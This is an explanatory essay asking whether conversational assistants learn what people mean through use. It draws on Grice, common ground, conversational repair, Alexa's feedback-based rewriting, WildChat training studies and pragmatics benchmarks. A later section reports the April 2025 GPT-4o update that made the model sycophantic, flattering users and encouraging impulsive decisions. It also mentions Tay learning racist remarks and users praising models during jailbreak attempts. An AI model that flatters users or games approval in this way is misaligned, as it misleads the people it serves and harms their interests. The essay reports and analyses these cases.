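# Can a conversational assistant come to know what people mean on any topic, and by when?

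## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

A conversational assistant, such as Siri, Alexa or ChatGPT, is a program that people address in ordinary language, typed or spoken, to get answers or have things done. Some developers have claimed that an assistant will learn to understand whatever people say to it if enough of them talk to it for long enough. One of them is Rollo Carpenter, who made Cleverbot, a chatbot that chose its replies by comparing the current conversation with stored ones. In 2017 he also gave a timescale, predicting that within ten years people would be conversing with machines as if the machines were intelligent.

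### What Carpenter said

Carpenter's ten-year forecast appears in *When we'll talk to computers (and they'll talk to us)*, a feature by the journalist Drew Turney on the Australian news site iTnews. The site dates the article 14 July 2017, so the ten years end in July 2027. Turney paraphrased the forecast rather than quoting it, and may have left out conditions that Carpenter attached. In the same article, the futurist James Canton made a bolder forecast, that general conversational AI would be everywhere in two to five years.

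Turney quotes Carpenter directly on the subject of data. "A huge amount of data can be gathered," Carpenter told him, adding that Cleverbot "constantly improves now" because of it and that developers would get more out of the same records later, with more computing power and better learning methods. He had held a version of this view for at least a decade. "I need more data," he said in MIT Technology Review's *how to be human* (2006). By then, thousands of people had talked with his programs online over nearly ten years, leaving him with several million utterances. He estimated that the software would need at least ten times as many to pass itself off as intelligent, and he was turning to call-centre data to supplement them. In 2006 he described what was missing as a quantity of conversation, and by 2017 the claim also included a number of years.

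Carpenter also made a more ambitious prediction than the forecast in the 2017 article, but gave no date for it. He described a time when machines would talk naturally, "genuinely understanding not only language but also needs", and predicted that people would then talk to them far more. The forecast could come true without that understanding, because people might converse with a machine *as if* it were intelligent even if it often misread them.

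### Three claims in one

The popular version of the idea combines the claims that use teaches understanding, that this understanding covers any topic, and that it takes about a decade to develop. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

Carpenter bases his case for learning from use on the variety of language. He told Turney that predicting every train of thought people might follow to get something done, and "every alternative way they could say every sentence", is too big a job "even for an army of Googlers". This is a good argument for learning from examples instead of writing the rules of conversation by hand, but the examples need not come from usage data, meaning records of what people said to an assistant, what it did and how they reacted. To show that usage data helps, one would want to compare two assistants that are alike except that only one has learned from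 it, and find that this one interprets people better. A popular assistant's improvement over several years is much weaker evidence, because its developers will have changed many other things in the meantime.

Breadth was the contentious part in 2017. Turney reported that most AI scientists expected conversational systems to work better in specialised fields, with a smaller and more accurate body of data. Tim Tuttle, the founder of the conversational software company MindMeld, pointed out that Siri and the Amazon Echo dealt with particular domains such as film times, calendars and home automation. He said there was "no general purpose universal natural language understanding today", though he thought the technology would soon be capable of it. In *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems*, the linguist Alessandro Lenci (2023) describes people as having a general ability to understand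 a potentially unlimited number of utterances and to cope with any communicative situation. People can do this without knowing about every topic. Someone who knows nothing about reinsurance can still follow a friend's complaint about a job in it, partly by asking questions. The test of the claim is how well an assistant understands people across a broad sample of the things they really talk about. Failure on a single topic would not refute it, since people also fail on some topics.

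Testing the claim about the decade requires a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true, and Turney's sentence does not contain one. Carpenter saw the difficulty himself. He said "The goalposts are constantly moving," because people get used to what machines can do and then revise their idea of what counts as intelligent. If the standard keeps rising, the forecast might never come true, however good the machines become, while a standard as loose as someone thanking a chatbot has already been met. A criterion based on how often the machine misunderstands people would be less affected by changing ideas of intelligence.

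If some assistant does understand people on any topic by July 2027 because its developers trained it on books and web pages, Carpenter would have been right about the date and the breadth but wrong about the cause. The way developers now build assistants makes this a realistic possibility.

### Where a language model gets its training

The assistants of 2026 run on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, that learns to predict text. In the most common kind, as Lenci explains, the network receives the beginning of a passage, such as "The dog is chasing a red", and estimates the probability of each possible next word given all the words before it, written P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁). Training compares each estimate with the word that came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable, repeating this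 across an enormous amount of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is the right answer. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining, and it uses text that people wrote for other purposes before anyone had used the assistant. GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed the original ChatGPT, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 499 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 3% of them from Wikipedia.

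Learning through use would come after pretraining. The pretraining text is mostly people addressing other people, whereas usage data shows people addressing the assistant and may also show whether they got what they wanted. If Carpenter's "several million" utterances were five million, ten times as many would be fifty million. At ten words each, that is half a billion words, roughly a thousandth of the text used to train GPT-3. Pretraining supplied the large amount of data he had asked for, but most of it did not come from conversations with a machine.

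Carpenter's claim concerns lasting improvement, carried from one set of conversations into others. Two other processes resemble this learning through use but are distinct from it. First, developers adjust a pretrained model with human feedback on the texts it generates. Lenci stresses how much manual labelling and correcting went into ChatGPT, but people whom a developer recruits to rate answers are not users with a problem of their own. Second, a language model takes in the current conversation as part of its input, so an instruction at the start can shape a reply an hour later. This does not change the model's parameters, and by itself it does nothing for the next person who opens the program.

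### What a speaker means

Knowing what people mean takes more than knowing what their words mean. Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957) begins by distinguishing two uses of the verb "mean". Spots can mean measles, but only if the patient has measles. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even if the conductor has miscounted. The rings have this meaning because somebody means something by them.

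Grice then tried to state what it is for a person to mean something. On his account, a person means something by an utterance when they intend it to produce an effect in an audience *by means of the audience's recognising that intention*. To ask what a speaker meant is to ask which effect the speaker intended to produce in this way. A man who drops another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder wants the detective to draw a conclusion, but he has not told the detective anything. Grice also gave the example of a policeman stopping a car. The driver brakes because there is a man in the road if he stands in her way, but if he waves, she brakes because she sees what he wants her to do.

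Speaker meaning is what a person means by a remark, and Grice observed that on a particular occasion it may well differ from the standard meaning of the words. Lenci gives an everyday example. John invites Mary to the cinema and she answers, "Tomorrow, you have an exam." Her sentence is about an exam, but she is turning him down. Linguists call her refusal an implicature, which is something a remark conveys without stating it.

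Speaker meaning also has an outer limit, which matters for Carpenter's talk of needs. Rob High, then the chief technology officer of IBM's Watson, complained to Turney that most chatbots stop at questions like "what's my account balance?", when the customer's real problem might be saving for college or getting ready to buy something. On Grice's account, the college fund is not part of what the customer *meant*, because only a speaker's primary intention counts towards the meaning of an utterance, not the further results the speaker hopes will follow. The customer meant to ask for a figure, and an assistant that supplies it has understood the remark. It is harder to say whether the assistant has grasped the customer's intent, the result the customer ultimately wants, and often nothing in the words will settle that.

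The obvious way to find out what someone meant is to ask. Grice thought that a speaker's declared plan is strong but not conclusive evidence of what she means, since she may announce that she will use a familiar expression in an unfamiliar way and then slip back into the familiar use. So speakers' own accounts of what they meant are a good answer key for testing an assistant, but they will contain some errors.

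### Common ground

Listeners work out what a speaker means from the words and from what they already share with the speaker, which is called common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* gives the example "She did it", which makes little sense unless the conversation has settled who "she" is and what "it" was. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker brought common ground into the study of conversation in 1978, and Stalnaker (2002) traced the term to lectures by Grice. In *Common Ground*, the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025) defines common ground as everything that the members of a group know, perceive or take for granted and also "believe they share".

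The words "believe they share" in that definition require more than two people having the same belief. In Clark's example, Ken and Maggy agree one morning to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect to meet there, believe that the other expects it, believe that the other believes this of them, and so on. Many theorists write this out as an endless list, in which they each have the information, they each have information that they each have it, and so forth. Clark objects that nobody could think this way. Just the first four lines come to 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 propositions for two people, and to more than 11,000 for a party of ten. He finds the philosopher David Lewis's idea more plausible, in which people rely on a shared *basis*. Ken and Maggy both know that they made an agreement out loud, and each can tell from the agreement that the other knows it too. An earlier message in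 the same chat could presumably serve as such a basis for a person and an assistant.

Clark distinguishes communal from personal common ground. Communal common ground is what members of a community can expect one another to know, even if they have never met. Doctors can say "infarction" to other doctors, and San Franciscans can say "Noe Valley" to other San Franciscans. Personal common ground comes from what particular people have experienced together, above all their past conversations. For example, only people who were there can tell which place is meant by "the place we went after the funeral."

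Clark doubts that chatbots share much personal or communal common ground with people. They have no childhood, home town or hobbies, which limits the personal common ground they can establish, and people do not identify them as engineers, Lutherans or Red Sox fans. Clark suggests that a nuclear physicist talking to a chatbot will wonder whether she can mention leptons as she would to a colleague. Her doubt is about what she can take for granted, so it would remain even if the model's training text contained every physics paper ever written. People who are unsure what a listener knows tend to spell things out or simplify, which changes the words the listener has to interpret. Still, a few well-judged replies about leptons might remove her doubt, much as they would with a stranger at a conference.

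### Inference from words and situation

Pragmatic inference means working out what a speaker means from their words and the situation. One way to make it precise is Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should shift a belief. Suppose someone says "it's cold in here" to a person sitting by an open window, and the speaker either wants the window shut or is just making a passing comment. The numbers below are invented.

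| What the speaker is doing | Probability before the remark | Chance of saying "it's cold in here" | Product | Probability after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting the window shut | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71% |
| Making a passing comment | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.14 ≈ 29% |

Before the remark, small talk was four times as likely as a request. But a person who wants the window shut has only a few natural ways to bring it up, and this is one of them, while a person making small talk could have mentioned the traffic or the biscuits. The remark is ten times as likely from the first speaker as from the second, which is enough to make a request the more likely meaning. The listener multiplies each starting probability by the chance of hearing those words, then divides each product by their total (0.14) so that the results add up to one.

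If both people instead know that the speaker opened the window herself five minutes ago because she likes fresh air, the starting probability of a request is 0.02. The probability that the same remark is a request is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.049), or about 17%, so the sensible listener stays seated. Only the common ground has changed, since the remark and the chances in the third column are the same as before.

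The example also suggests what an assistant could and could not learn from large numbers of strangers. The third column describes how people in general put things, and a machine might estimate it well from enough examples of people talking. The second column depends on this room and this speaker. The division is imperfect, because some people hint all the time and others never do, so the third column also varies from person to person. But the distinction gives a reason to expect that more data from everybody will help with some misunderstandings and not with others.

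Nor does the listener have to act on 71%. She can say, "Shall I shut the window?"

### How often people misunderstand one another

Her question is an example of repair, the moves by which speakers notice and correct a misunderstanding. Clark quotes a real exchange in which Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. Nina, unsure of what she has heard, says, "Have a car?" She answers no only after Roger says yeah. Clark thinks people build their common ground through such exchanges, and that they are content to do it "well enough for current purposes" without waiting for certainty.

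People often need to repair communication problems, even when talking with family and friends. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) filmed informal conversations in twelve languages from eight language families, including Lao, Russian, Siwu (a language of Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. For each language, a researcher transcribed about four hours of talk, taken in ten-minute stretches from as many conversations as possible, and marked every point at which a listener signalled trouble with what someone had just said. They found 2,053 such signals in 48.5 hours, or one every 1.4 minutes on average.

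Three kinds of signal accounted for 92% of the cases on average. A listener could show there was a problem without saying what it was ("Huh?"), ask about one part of what was said ("Who?") or offer a guess for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). In all twelve languages, listeners tended to choose the most specific kind they could manage, though "Huh?" would have been less work. A guess like "She had a boy?" leaves the speaker little to do but say yes, which helps explain why repair interrupts conversation so little. On average, the signal and the fix together were no longer than the utterance they fixed.

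The rate of one signal every 1.4 minutes differs from the rate at which people misunderstand each other. The count is higher because it includes trouble with hearing, and the researchers found that noise or overlapping talk made an open "Huh?" about twice as likely as in untroubled conditions. But it omits cases where the listener confidently took the wrong meaning and said nothing, or where the speaker spotted the problem first. Written exchanges may also differ from face-to-face conversation. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* (2025) treats misunderstanding as unavoidable in social interaction, and reports that Reddit users often start repairs and leave them unfinished.

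People who know each other well and are in the same room still check what was meant every minute or two, so an assistant that occasionally asks "which one?" is behaving as people do. If an assistant never asks, it is either guessing or interpreting far better than any human does.

### Three standards

"Knows what people mean" could be a low standard or a very high one, and evidence that an assistant meets one standard may be irrelevant to another. Three standards cover most of what people seem to have in mind.

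The lowest standard is useful replies most of the time. An assistant meets it if people get a reply that serves their purpose for well over half of the things they actually bring to it. The standard doesn't compare the assistant with human listeners. Its weakness is that an average can hide failure on whole topics. An assistant could answer every question about the weather, fail at every question about a family quarrel, and still pass if people ask about the weather often enough. A claim about *any* topic needs good results on each topic. The consequences of a mistake matter too. Clark's criterion, "well enough for current purposes", is stricter for a conversation about drug doses than for one about film recommendations.

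A stricter standard is parity with an attentive human stranger. The assistant must misread people no more often than a willing adult who speaks the same language, has never met the speaker, has the same words to go on and can ask questions. The stranger shares communal common ground with the speaker but no personal common ground. This standard requires a human baseline, the score that people get on the same test, and the choice of people can decide the result. No single stranger knows every subject, so for talk among cardiologists the right comparison is a cardiologist from another hospital. Outperforming a layperson there would not show much. A stranger in the room would also feel the draught and see the speaker shiver. If both the stranger and the assistant get only a transcript, the comparison is a fair test of how well the assistant interprets text, but it is weaker evidence of how the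 assistant would do in the room.

The most demanding standard is parity with someone who knows the speaker, such as a partner, an old friend or a colleague of ten years. That person can make sense of "the usual", and may know that this particular speaker's "it's fine" is a complaint. Parity with them requires personal common ground, which no amount of data from other people can supply. It does not require an end to misunderstanding, since the people Dingemanse and colleagues recorded were friends and relatives, and they still stopped each other every 1.4 minutes to clear something up.

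An assistant that met only the lowest of these standards might fulfill Carpenter's dated forecast that people would converse with machines as if they were intelligent. He also hoped, without giving a date, for machines that genuinely understand language and needs. Such machines would need at least the stranger's level of skill, and probably the friend's when people have not put their needs into words.

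## Can an assistant learn what people mean from heavy use?

### Reusing what people have said

Cleverbot learned almost entirely from use. According to Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*, the program kept every conversation in a database. When someone typed "How are you?", it looked up earlier uses of those words and gave a reply that a person had once typed in answer. Tens of thousands of stored replies might fit, so it also used words and phrases from earlier in the current conversation to choose one. The online version searched the database three times before replying. For Turing tests, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person, Carpenter used a version that searched it 42 times.

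Carpenter got the tenfold increase in utterances he had asked for in 2006. By the early 2010s, Live Science put the total at about 65 million conversations. At one competition, 59% of the people who chatted with the program took it for a human.

Cleverbot's replies sounded human because humans had written them, which is no evidence that the program had worked out what anyone meant. The method could also produce contradictory replies, a problem that more data would not obviously fix. MIT Technology Review printed transcripts from the 2006 Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest that Carpenter's program won under the name Joan. When a judge asked whether it was sure of something, Joan answered that it was easy to be sure "when you're 26 years old!" Two replies later, it said it was 9,432 years old. The two answers presumably came from different people's conversations, where each would have been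 reasonable.

### Learning from the second attempt

Siri and Alexa did more practical work than Cleverbot, and they sorted what people said into categories. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) describes how Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, did this. Speech recognition turned the sound into words. The next component assigned the words to a subject area and an "intent", and picked out the details needed to act. "Play despicable me" became a request about music, with the intent of playing something and the album name "despicable me". An intent here is an entry on a list that developers wrote, so it is narrower than the result a user wants.

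Developers usually improved these components by paying people to transcribe and label requests. As Alexa covered more subjects, this became slow and expensive, so the Amazon team looked for corrections that customers were already supplying. Suppose Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" and can't find the artist. Some customers give up, but others try again more clearly and get the band Imagine Dragons, which shows what they meant the first time.

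The team collected three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers and cut them into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between one request and the next. A session counted as a failure if the customer told Alexa to stop, or gave up after Alexa could not handle the request. Otherwise it counted as a success. The team then built a Markov chain, which is a map of how often each request leads to each other request, to success or to failure. For a troublesome request *s* and a possible replacement *t*, the score was

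P(success | *t*) × Σₙ P(reaching *t* from *s* in *n* steps).

In an invented example, 100 customers make a request that comes out as "play maj and dragons". Of these, 60 give up and 40 try "play imagine dragons", which works nine times in ten. The replacement scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, while the original request scores zero because it never works. Alexa would therefore make the substitution without asking, and the next customer would get the band on the first attempt, even if she would otherwise have given up.

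Annotators judged 5,679 of Alexa's rewrites of requests and found 93.4% accurate. In a live trial of more than two weeks, Ponnusamy and colleagues compared requests that Alexa rewrote with similar requests it left unchanged, and rewriting cut the failure rate by more than 30%. Three months after launch, rewrites that significantly improved results outnumbered those that worsened them by 11.8 to 1.

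This is good evidence that an assistant can learn something from use, since the two groups of requests differed only in the rewriting. But the measure of failure was imperfect. A separate model judged it from the customer's words and Alexa's response, so a customer who accepted the wrong song without complaint would probably have been counted as satisfied.

This method was also limited to rewriting requests into ones that Alexa's existing components could handle. From the logs, Alexa learned to rewrite "don't ever play that song again" as "thumbs down this song", but it could not learn from them how to discuss why someone had stopped liking the song.

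Some rewrites were wrong because customers had settled for something else. Alexa learned to turn "play carter five by lil wayne" into a request for *Carter Four*. The team suggested that the logs may have covered a period when the original request usually failed, so customers asked for something similar instead. Another Alexa team pointed out in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* (2022) that once a rewrite is in use, later logs record customers' reactions to the rewrite, and that a system that ignores this makes more errors over time. Their method took account of how well each rewrite had performed, and reduced defects by up to 31%.

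### People answering while software watched

In 2015 Facebook tried to collect better feedback, on a much wider range of requests. Its assistant M, which it offered to a few thousand Messenger users, could buy gifts, book restaurants and arrange travel. Facebook called M "a human-trained system". The software suggested a reply, and a contractor either sent it or wrote a better one. Either choice gave the software feedback on its suggestion, as BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* explains. Amazon had to guess what customers wanted from their second attempts, whereas Facebook had contractors to work it out. The company said M had soon learned, for example, to ask users who wanted flowers about their budget and where to send them.

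The Information's *Behind Facebook's Messenger Missteps* reported that people still did most of M's work. Facebook's researchers had first estimated that M would need tens of thousands of queries before it could book a restaurant without human help. A person with knowledge of the planning told the reporter that the estimate later rose to many millions. Leek (2016), in *Should I make a chatbot or a better FAQ?*, discussed the same increase and described the general approach as paying people to be the training set, then building the software from what they did. Laurent Landowski, who led M, was unsure how long it would take. "Sometimes we say this is three years, or five years," he told MIT Technology Review, as quoted in Big Medium's *Facebook's Perfect, Impossible Chatbot*. "But maybe it's 10 years or more."

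In 2017 Facebook released a version of M that worked without human help, and Opus Research's *The New M* (2017) described it as dramatically scaled down. It suggested actions in people's conversations, such as sharing your location when a friend asked "Where are you?" The original M closed in January 2018. Facebook told BuzzFeed News that it had started the project to learn what people needed and expected of an assistant and had learned a lot, but did not say that the automation had failed. Cost was probably a large part of the reason for the closure, since contractors had answered queries around the clock for more than two years, and Big Medium notes that the design was too expensive to extend to Messenger's 1.2 billion users.

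M was a weak test of heavy use, though. If 5,000 people had each made one request a day, all for restaurants, they would have needed more than five years to make ten million requests. M shows that a few thousand users were too few for the methods of 2015, even with a person correcting every mistake.

### Why rare requests defeat stored answers

Besides using M for restaurants, people had it draw pictures, argue with a cable company and send parrots to a news organisation. If people keep asking for things nobody has asked for before, or in words nobody has used, a record of old requests will remain incomplete.

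The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, puts a number on this. Suppose an assistant has logged a million requests, and 400,000 of them have wordings that occur only once in the log. The estimated chance that the next request has a wording not in the log is

400,000 / 1,000,000 = 40%.

Of the million requests in the log, 400,000 have wording that appears nowhere else in it. If any of the million was equally likely to have arrived last, there was a 40% chance that the last one was new when it came. The chance should be about the same for the next request, provided that it comes from the same sort of people talking about the same sort of things. A new hit song, for example, would raise it.

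A longer log helps, but the improvement can be slow. If the log grew to two million requests and 700,000 of them had wordings that appeared only once, the chance that the next request had a new wording would still be 35%.

Alexa stored rewrites as pairs, such as "play babe shark" with "play baby shark", so it had no rewrite for wording that wasn't stored. A program can instead use the closest entry, much as Cleverbot did, but that entry may differ from the request by one word that changes the meaning, as with *Carter Five* and *Carter Four*.

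A model that generalises can apply the patterns it learns to new wordings. Ponnusamy and colleagues also trained a neural network on pairs of failed and successful requests. It learned, for example, that people who say only the name of a song usually want to hear it, and it could apply this to a title that wasn't in the logs. The network's rewrites were accurate only 55.2% of the time, against 93.4% for the table, but the team compared them on requests for which the table had an entry. The table would have no entry for the 40% of requests in the invented log that are new, so even a mediocre guess might be an improvement there.

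Language models can draw on much more than that network could when interpreting a new wording. Someone may never have said "Stick on that dragons band my daughter's always going on about" before, but pretraining text contains plenty of examples of people sticking music on, of bands and of daughters. A new wording can also express a familiar thought. So if 40% of wordings are new, an assistant won't necessarily misunderstand 40% of them. It can also misunderstand a familiar sentence like "it's cold in here".

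### What a decade taught Siri and Alexa

Seven years after Siri came to the iPhone in 2011, Norman Winarsky, a co-founder of the original Siri company, told the journalist Corinne Purtill that the assistant had fallen short of his predictions. In *A Siri creator is surprised by how much Siri still can't do*, Purtill wrote that Siri had improved vastly since its earliest days and was great for reminders, the weather and sending texts, but that it sometimes stumbled over spoken requests and was dull to talk to. Winarsky attributed this partly to Apple's decision to launch Siri as a helper for every area of life. Its founders had planned a travel and entertainment concierge that would learn to do a small job flawlessly before taking on related ones.

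Assistants gained open-ended conversation when their design changed. Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of Alexa built on language models, in February 2025. Apple now advertises a new Siri AI for open-ended questions and "natural, back-and-forth conversations" on virtually any topic. These are Apple's claims about its own product, but it did not make them for the old Siri after a decade of use.

The order in which companies succeeded also suggests that pretraining contributed most of the gain. OpenAI had no mass-market assistant before it released ChatGPT in November 2022, yet ChatGPT could talk about almost anything from its first day. Apple and Amazon had years of records from millions of people. If such records had mattered most, Apple or Amazon should have built such an assistant first.

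However, the old assistants were poorly suited to learning from their users. A program that sorts requests into a fixed list of intents cannot learn from its logs to do something that isn't on the list. People also adapt to what a machine can do, so they presumably gave Alexa many commands about music and volume and told it little about their family problems. A decade of heavy use was not enough for programs like Siri and Alexa, but we can't infer from that what a language model could learn from the same records.

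### Training a language model on its conversations

A pretrained model goes through further training before people use it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. First, developers train the model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. Then they give it prompts, score its responses, and adjust it to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores come from several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Users can contribute directly by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

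Users contribute much more through what they type. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, studied WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. The team, mostly at Meta, used another model to classify users' messages and found that 26.5% were further attempts at an earlier request, with some feedback on what was wrong, while only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages were attempts of this kind.

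The researchers turned these complaints into training data. Suppose a user asks a question, gets a vague answer and then asks for statistics. The model rewrites its first answer to include them. Training then makes the model more likely to answer the *first* message with the rewrite, and less likely to answer it with the vague original. The researchers hoped that the next person with a similar question would get the statistics without complaining.

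Jin and colleagues started from a small version of Meta's Llama that had already been through pretraining and further training. They then had another model judge whether each reply was better than ChatGPT's original one, and the table shows how often it was.

| Version of the model | Better at following the request | Better overall |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on WildChat | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without seeing users' feedback | 41.3% | 46.3% |
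| Trained on rewrites guided by users' feedback | 45.5% | 52.0% |

The total gain was large, at 19.5 points, and ten human participants preferred the trained model to the original in 72.6% of comparisons. But 13.8 of those points appeared when the model rewrote its answers without seeing any feedback. Users' feedback on the answers added the other 5.7 points, a little over a quarter of the total. The users' requests were still useful in the middle row because they gave the model realistic things to practise on, though collecting requests is more modest than learning from users' corrections.

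The study also supports Carpenter's belief that large numbers of people help. Training on a few conversations from each of 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of conversation from ten heavy users. Jin and colleagues expect bigger gains from a model that keeps learning while people use it, but they worked with a fixed set of old conversations.

Two studies from 2026 also got results from ordinary conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* trained models on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, with no ratings or labels. The models improved on every test the researchers ran, including tests of following instructions and of general knowledge. *WildReward* used real conversations to train a reward model, which scores replies so that another model can learn from the scores. Most of the feedback in the conversations was implicit, so the researchers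 added a step to detect satisfaction that users had not put into words. Another step checked refusals, since users can be annoyed by a refusal that was right.

None of this would have helped Cleverbot much. To learn from "no, I meant the other one", a system has to recognize it as a complaint and work out what it is about and how to fix the problem. Jin and colleagues note that this kind of feedback used to be hard to extract, and that modern language models have made it easier. Usage data may well matter more now than in 2017, but largely because pretraining has produced models that can interpret it.

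### What goes wrong

Even modern models often miss users' feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) marked by hand every message that contained feedback in 109 conversations, then gave the same job to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. It found only 36% of the messages they had marked, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained no feedback.

Praise was a poor guide to quality. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than messages chosen at random, and when the researchers read them, they found users congratulating a model for going along with improper requests. Some users were encouraging the model as part of an attempt to "jailbreak" it, which means talking it out of its safety rules. A system that repeats whatever earns praise will learn from these users too.

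Liu and colleagues then trained two small models in several ways. Rewarding replies that users had praised and penalising those they had criticised gave mixed results. One model, Vicuna, scored 26.0 on a test of long and complex requests before this training, and 21.3 or 24.3 afterwards, depending on which set of conversations it was trained on. Copying a stronger model worked more reliably. When Vicuna learned from fresh answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to randomly chosen requests, its score rose to about 29.

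The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini take users' complaints into account when it wrote the new answers. With the WildChat conversations, this helped both models on a test of short questions. On the long, complex requests, however, Vicuna scored 23.4 instead of 28.7, and Mistral 31.8 instead of 56.2. Liu and colleagues suggest that one reason may be that those requests were already clear. A model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow people's written requests less closely.

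This conflicts with the results of Jin and colleagues, who did better with feedback than without it. Filtering may explain the difference, because Jin and colleagues threw out low-quality examples, including rewrites that scored worse than the original answer. Without the filters, their gain on real conversations shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. Yet the models in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* improved when trained on raw conversations, so filtering may not be necessary for every method. All these experiments support a limited version of the causal claim, that learning from users can make an already capable model somewhat better if its developers choose carefully what it learns.

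Developers have had trouble with that choice before. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay in 2016, expecting it to improve at conversation by talking with the public. Users soon taught it to make racist remarks, according to Fortune's *Facebook creates the most human chatbot yet* (2020).

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, even though users meant no harm. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

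In its longer account on 2 May, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy only partly to users' ratings. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside changes to the model's memory and to how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

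A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply, but people may well like a reply based on a flattering misreading of them. Someone who half wants to be talked out of resigning may still enjoy being told the decision is brave, and their thumbs-up will look the same as one for a reply based on a completely accurate reading.

OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision.

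## How well do today's systems interpret a single remark?

Users' ratings measure understanding indirectly. Researchers can measure it more directly by giving a model a remark whose meaning they already know and checking how the model interprets it. Most of these tests use single remarks, the simplest case because the input contains everything the model needs at once.

### How the tests work

A typical question has a short scene, a remark and several interpretations to choose from. One interpretation is what the speaker meant, and at least one other usually takes the words literally. Here are three invented examples.

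| Type of remark | Scene and remark | What the speaker means | Face-value reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature | Ana asks her flatmate if there is any marmalade left. He says, "The shop's open until ten." | There is none left. | He is telling her the shop's hours. |
| Irony | Two removal men drop a wardrobe down a flight of stairs. Its owner says, "Careful, you nearly scratched it." | They have been very careless. | She is relieved that it has no scratches. |
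| Indirect request | A man on a night bus is watching videos at full volume. The woman next to him says, "Have you lost your headphones?" | Please turn the sound off. | She wants to know where his headphones are. |

A model that guesses will still get some answers right. If it answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing, and guesses evenly among *n* options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. A score of 70% then suggests that it answered 60% of the questions correctly without guessing if there were four options, but only 40% if there were two. This correction is rough because models don't guess evenly when a wrong option looks plausible.

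In 2022, Laura Ruis and colleagues tested models on indirect replies that meant either yes or no. Models trained to follow instructions did much better than models with only pretraining. In 2023, Jennifer Hu and colleagues compared models with people on a wider set of tasks called PragMega. The models did worst relative to people on humour, irony and remarks that openly break a rule of conversation. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (Sato, Kawano and Yoshino, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, when given a summary of Grice's theory of conversation along with the questions, scored above Hu's human baseline on the five PragMega tasks it used.

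### Scripted scenes and sitcoms

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, asked eight models 1,886 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. In each language, 165 questions use purpose-written scenes, 718 ask whether an indirect reply means yes or no, and 60 use dialogue from a sitcom (*The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese). The English scenes come from PragMega. In the Chinese versions of the scenes and the yes-or-no questions, the researchers replaced names, idioms and cultural references that would not have worked in translation.

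The questions cover eight phenomena: implicature, irony, indirect speech, metaphor, humour, deceit, coherence (whether two sentences make a sensible story) and maxims. Maxims are Grice's rules of conversation, such as being truthful and relevant, and a speaker can hint at something by openly breaking one. In one scene, a man asks his date where she lives, and she says she lives on the moon because she doesn't want him to know.

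Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did best in both languages. In English it averaged 97.5% on the purpose-written scenes and 86.4% across the four kinds of question based on dialogue. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with human scores where Cao and colleagues collected them.

| Questions | Gemini, English | All eight models, English | People, English | Gemini, Chinese | All eight models, Chinese | People, Chinese |
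|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-written scenes | 97.5 | 73.6 | – | 94.7 | 69.3 | – |
| Yes-or-no replies | 85.8 | 70.4 | – | 88.9 | 70.0 | – |
| Sitcom humour | 78.3 | 41.7 | 66.0 | 85.0 | 42.3 | 66.5 |
| Sitcom irony | 95.0 | 54.4 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 52.3 | 90.0 |
| Sitcom maxims | 86.7 | 52.7 | 79.0 | 90.0 | 49.0 | 91.0 |

On the sitcom questions, Gemini averaged 86.7% in English, compared with 76.7% for native speakers, and 90.0% in Chinese, compared with 82.5%. The other seven models all averaged below native speakers in both languages. So one model has already matched attentive strangers reading the same transcript, though only for television dialogue in two languages with abundant written text.

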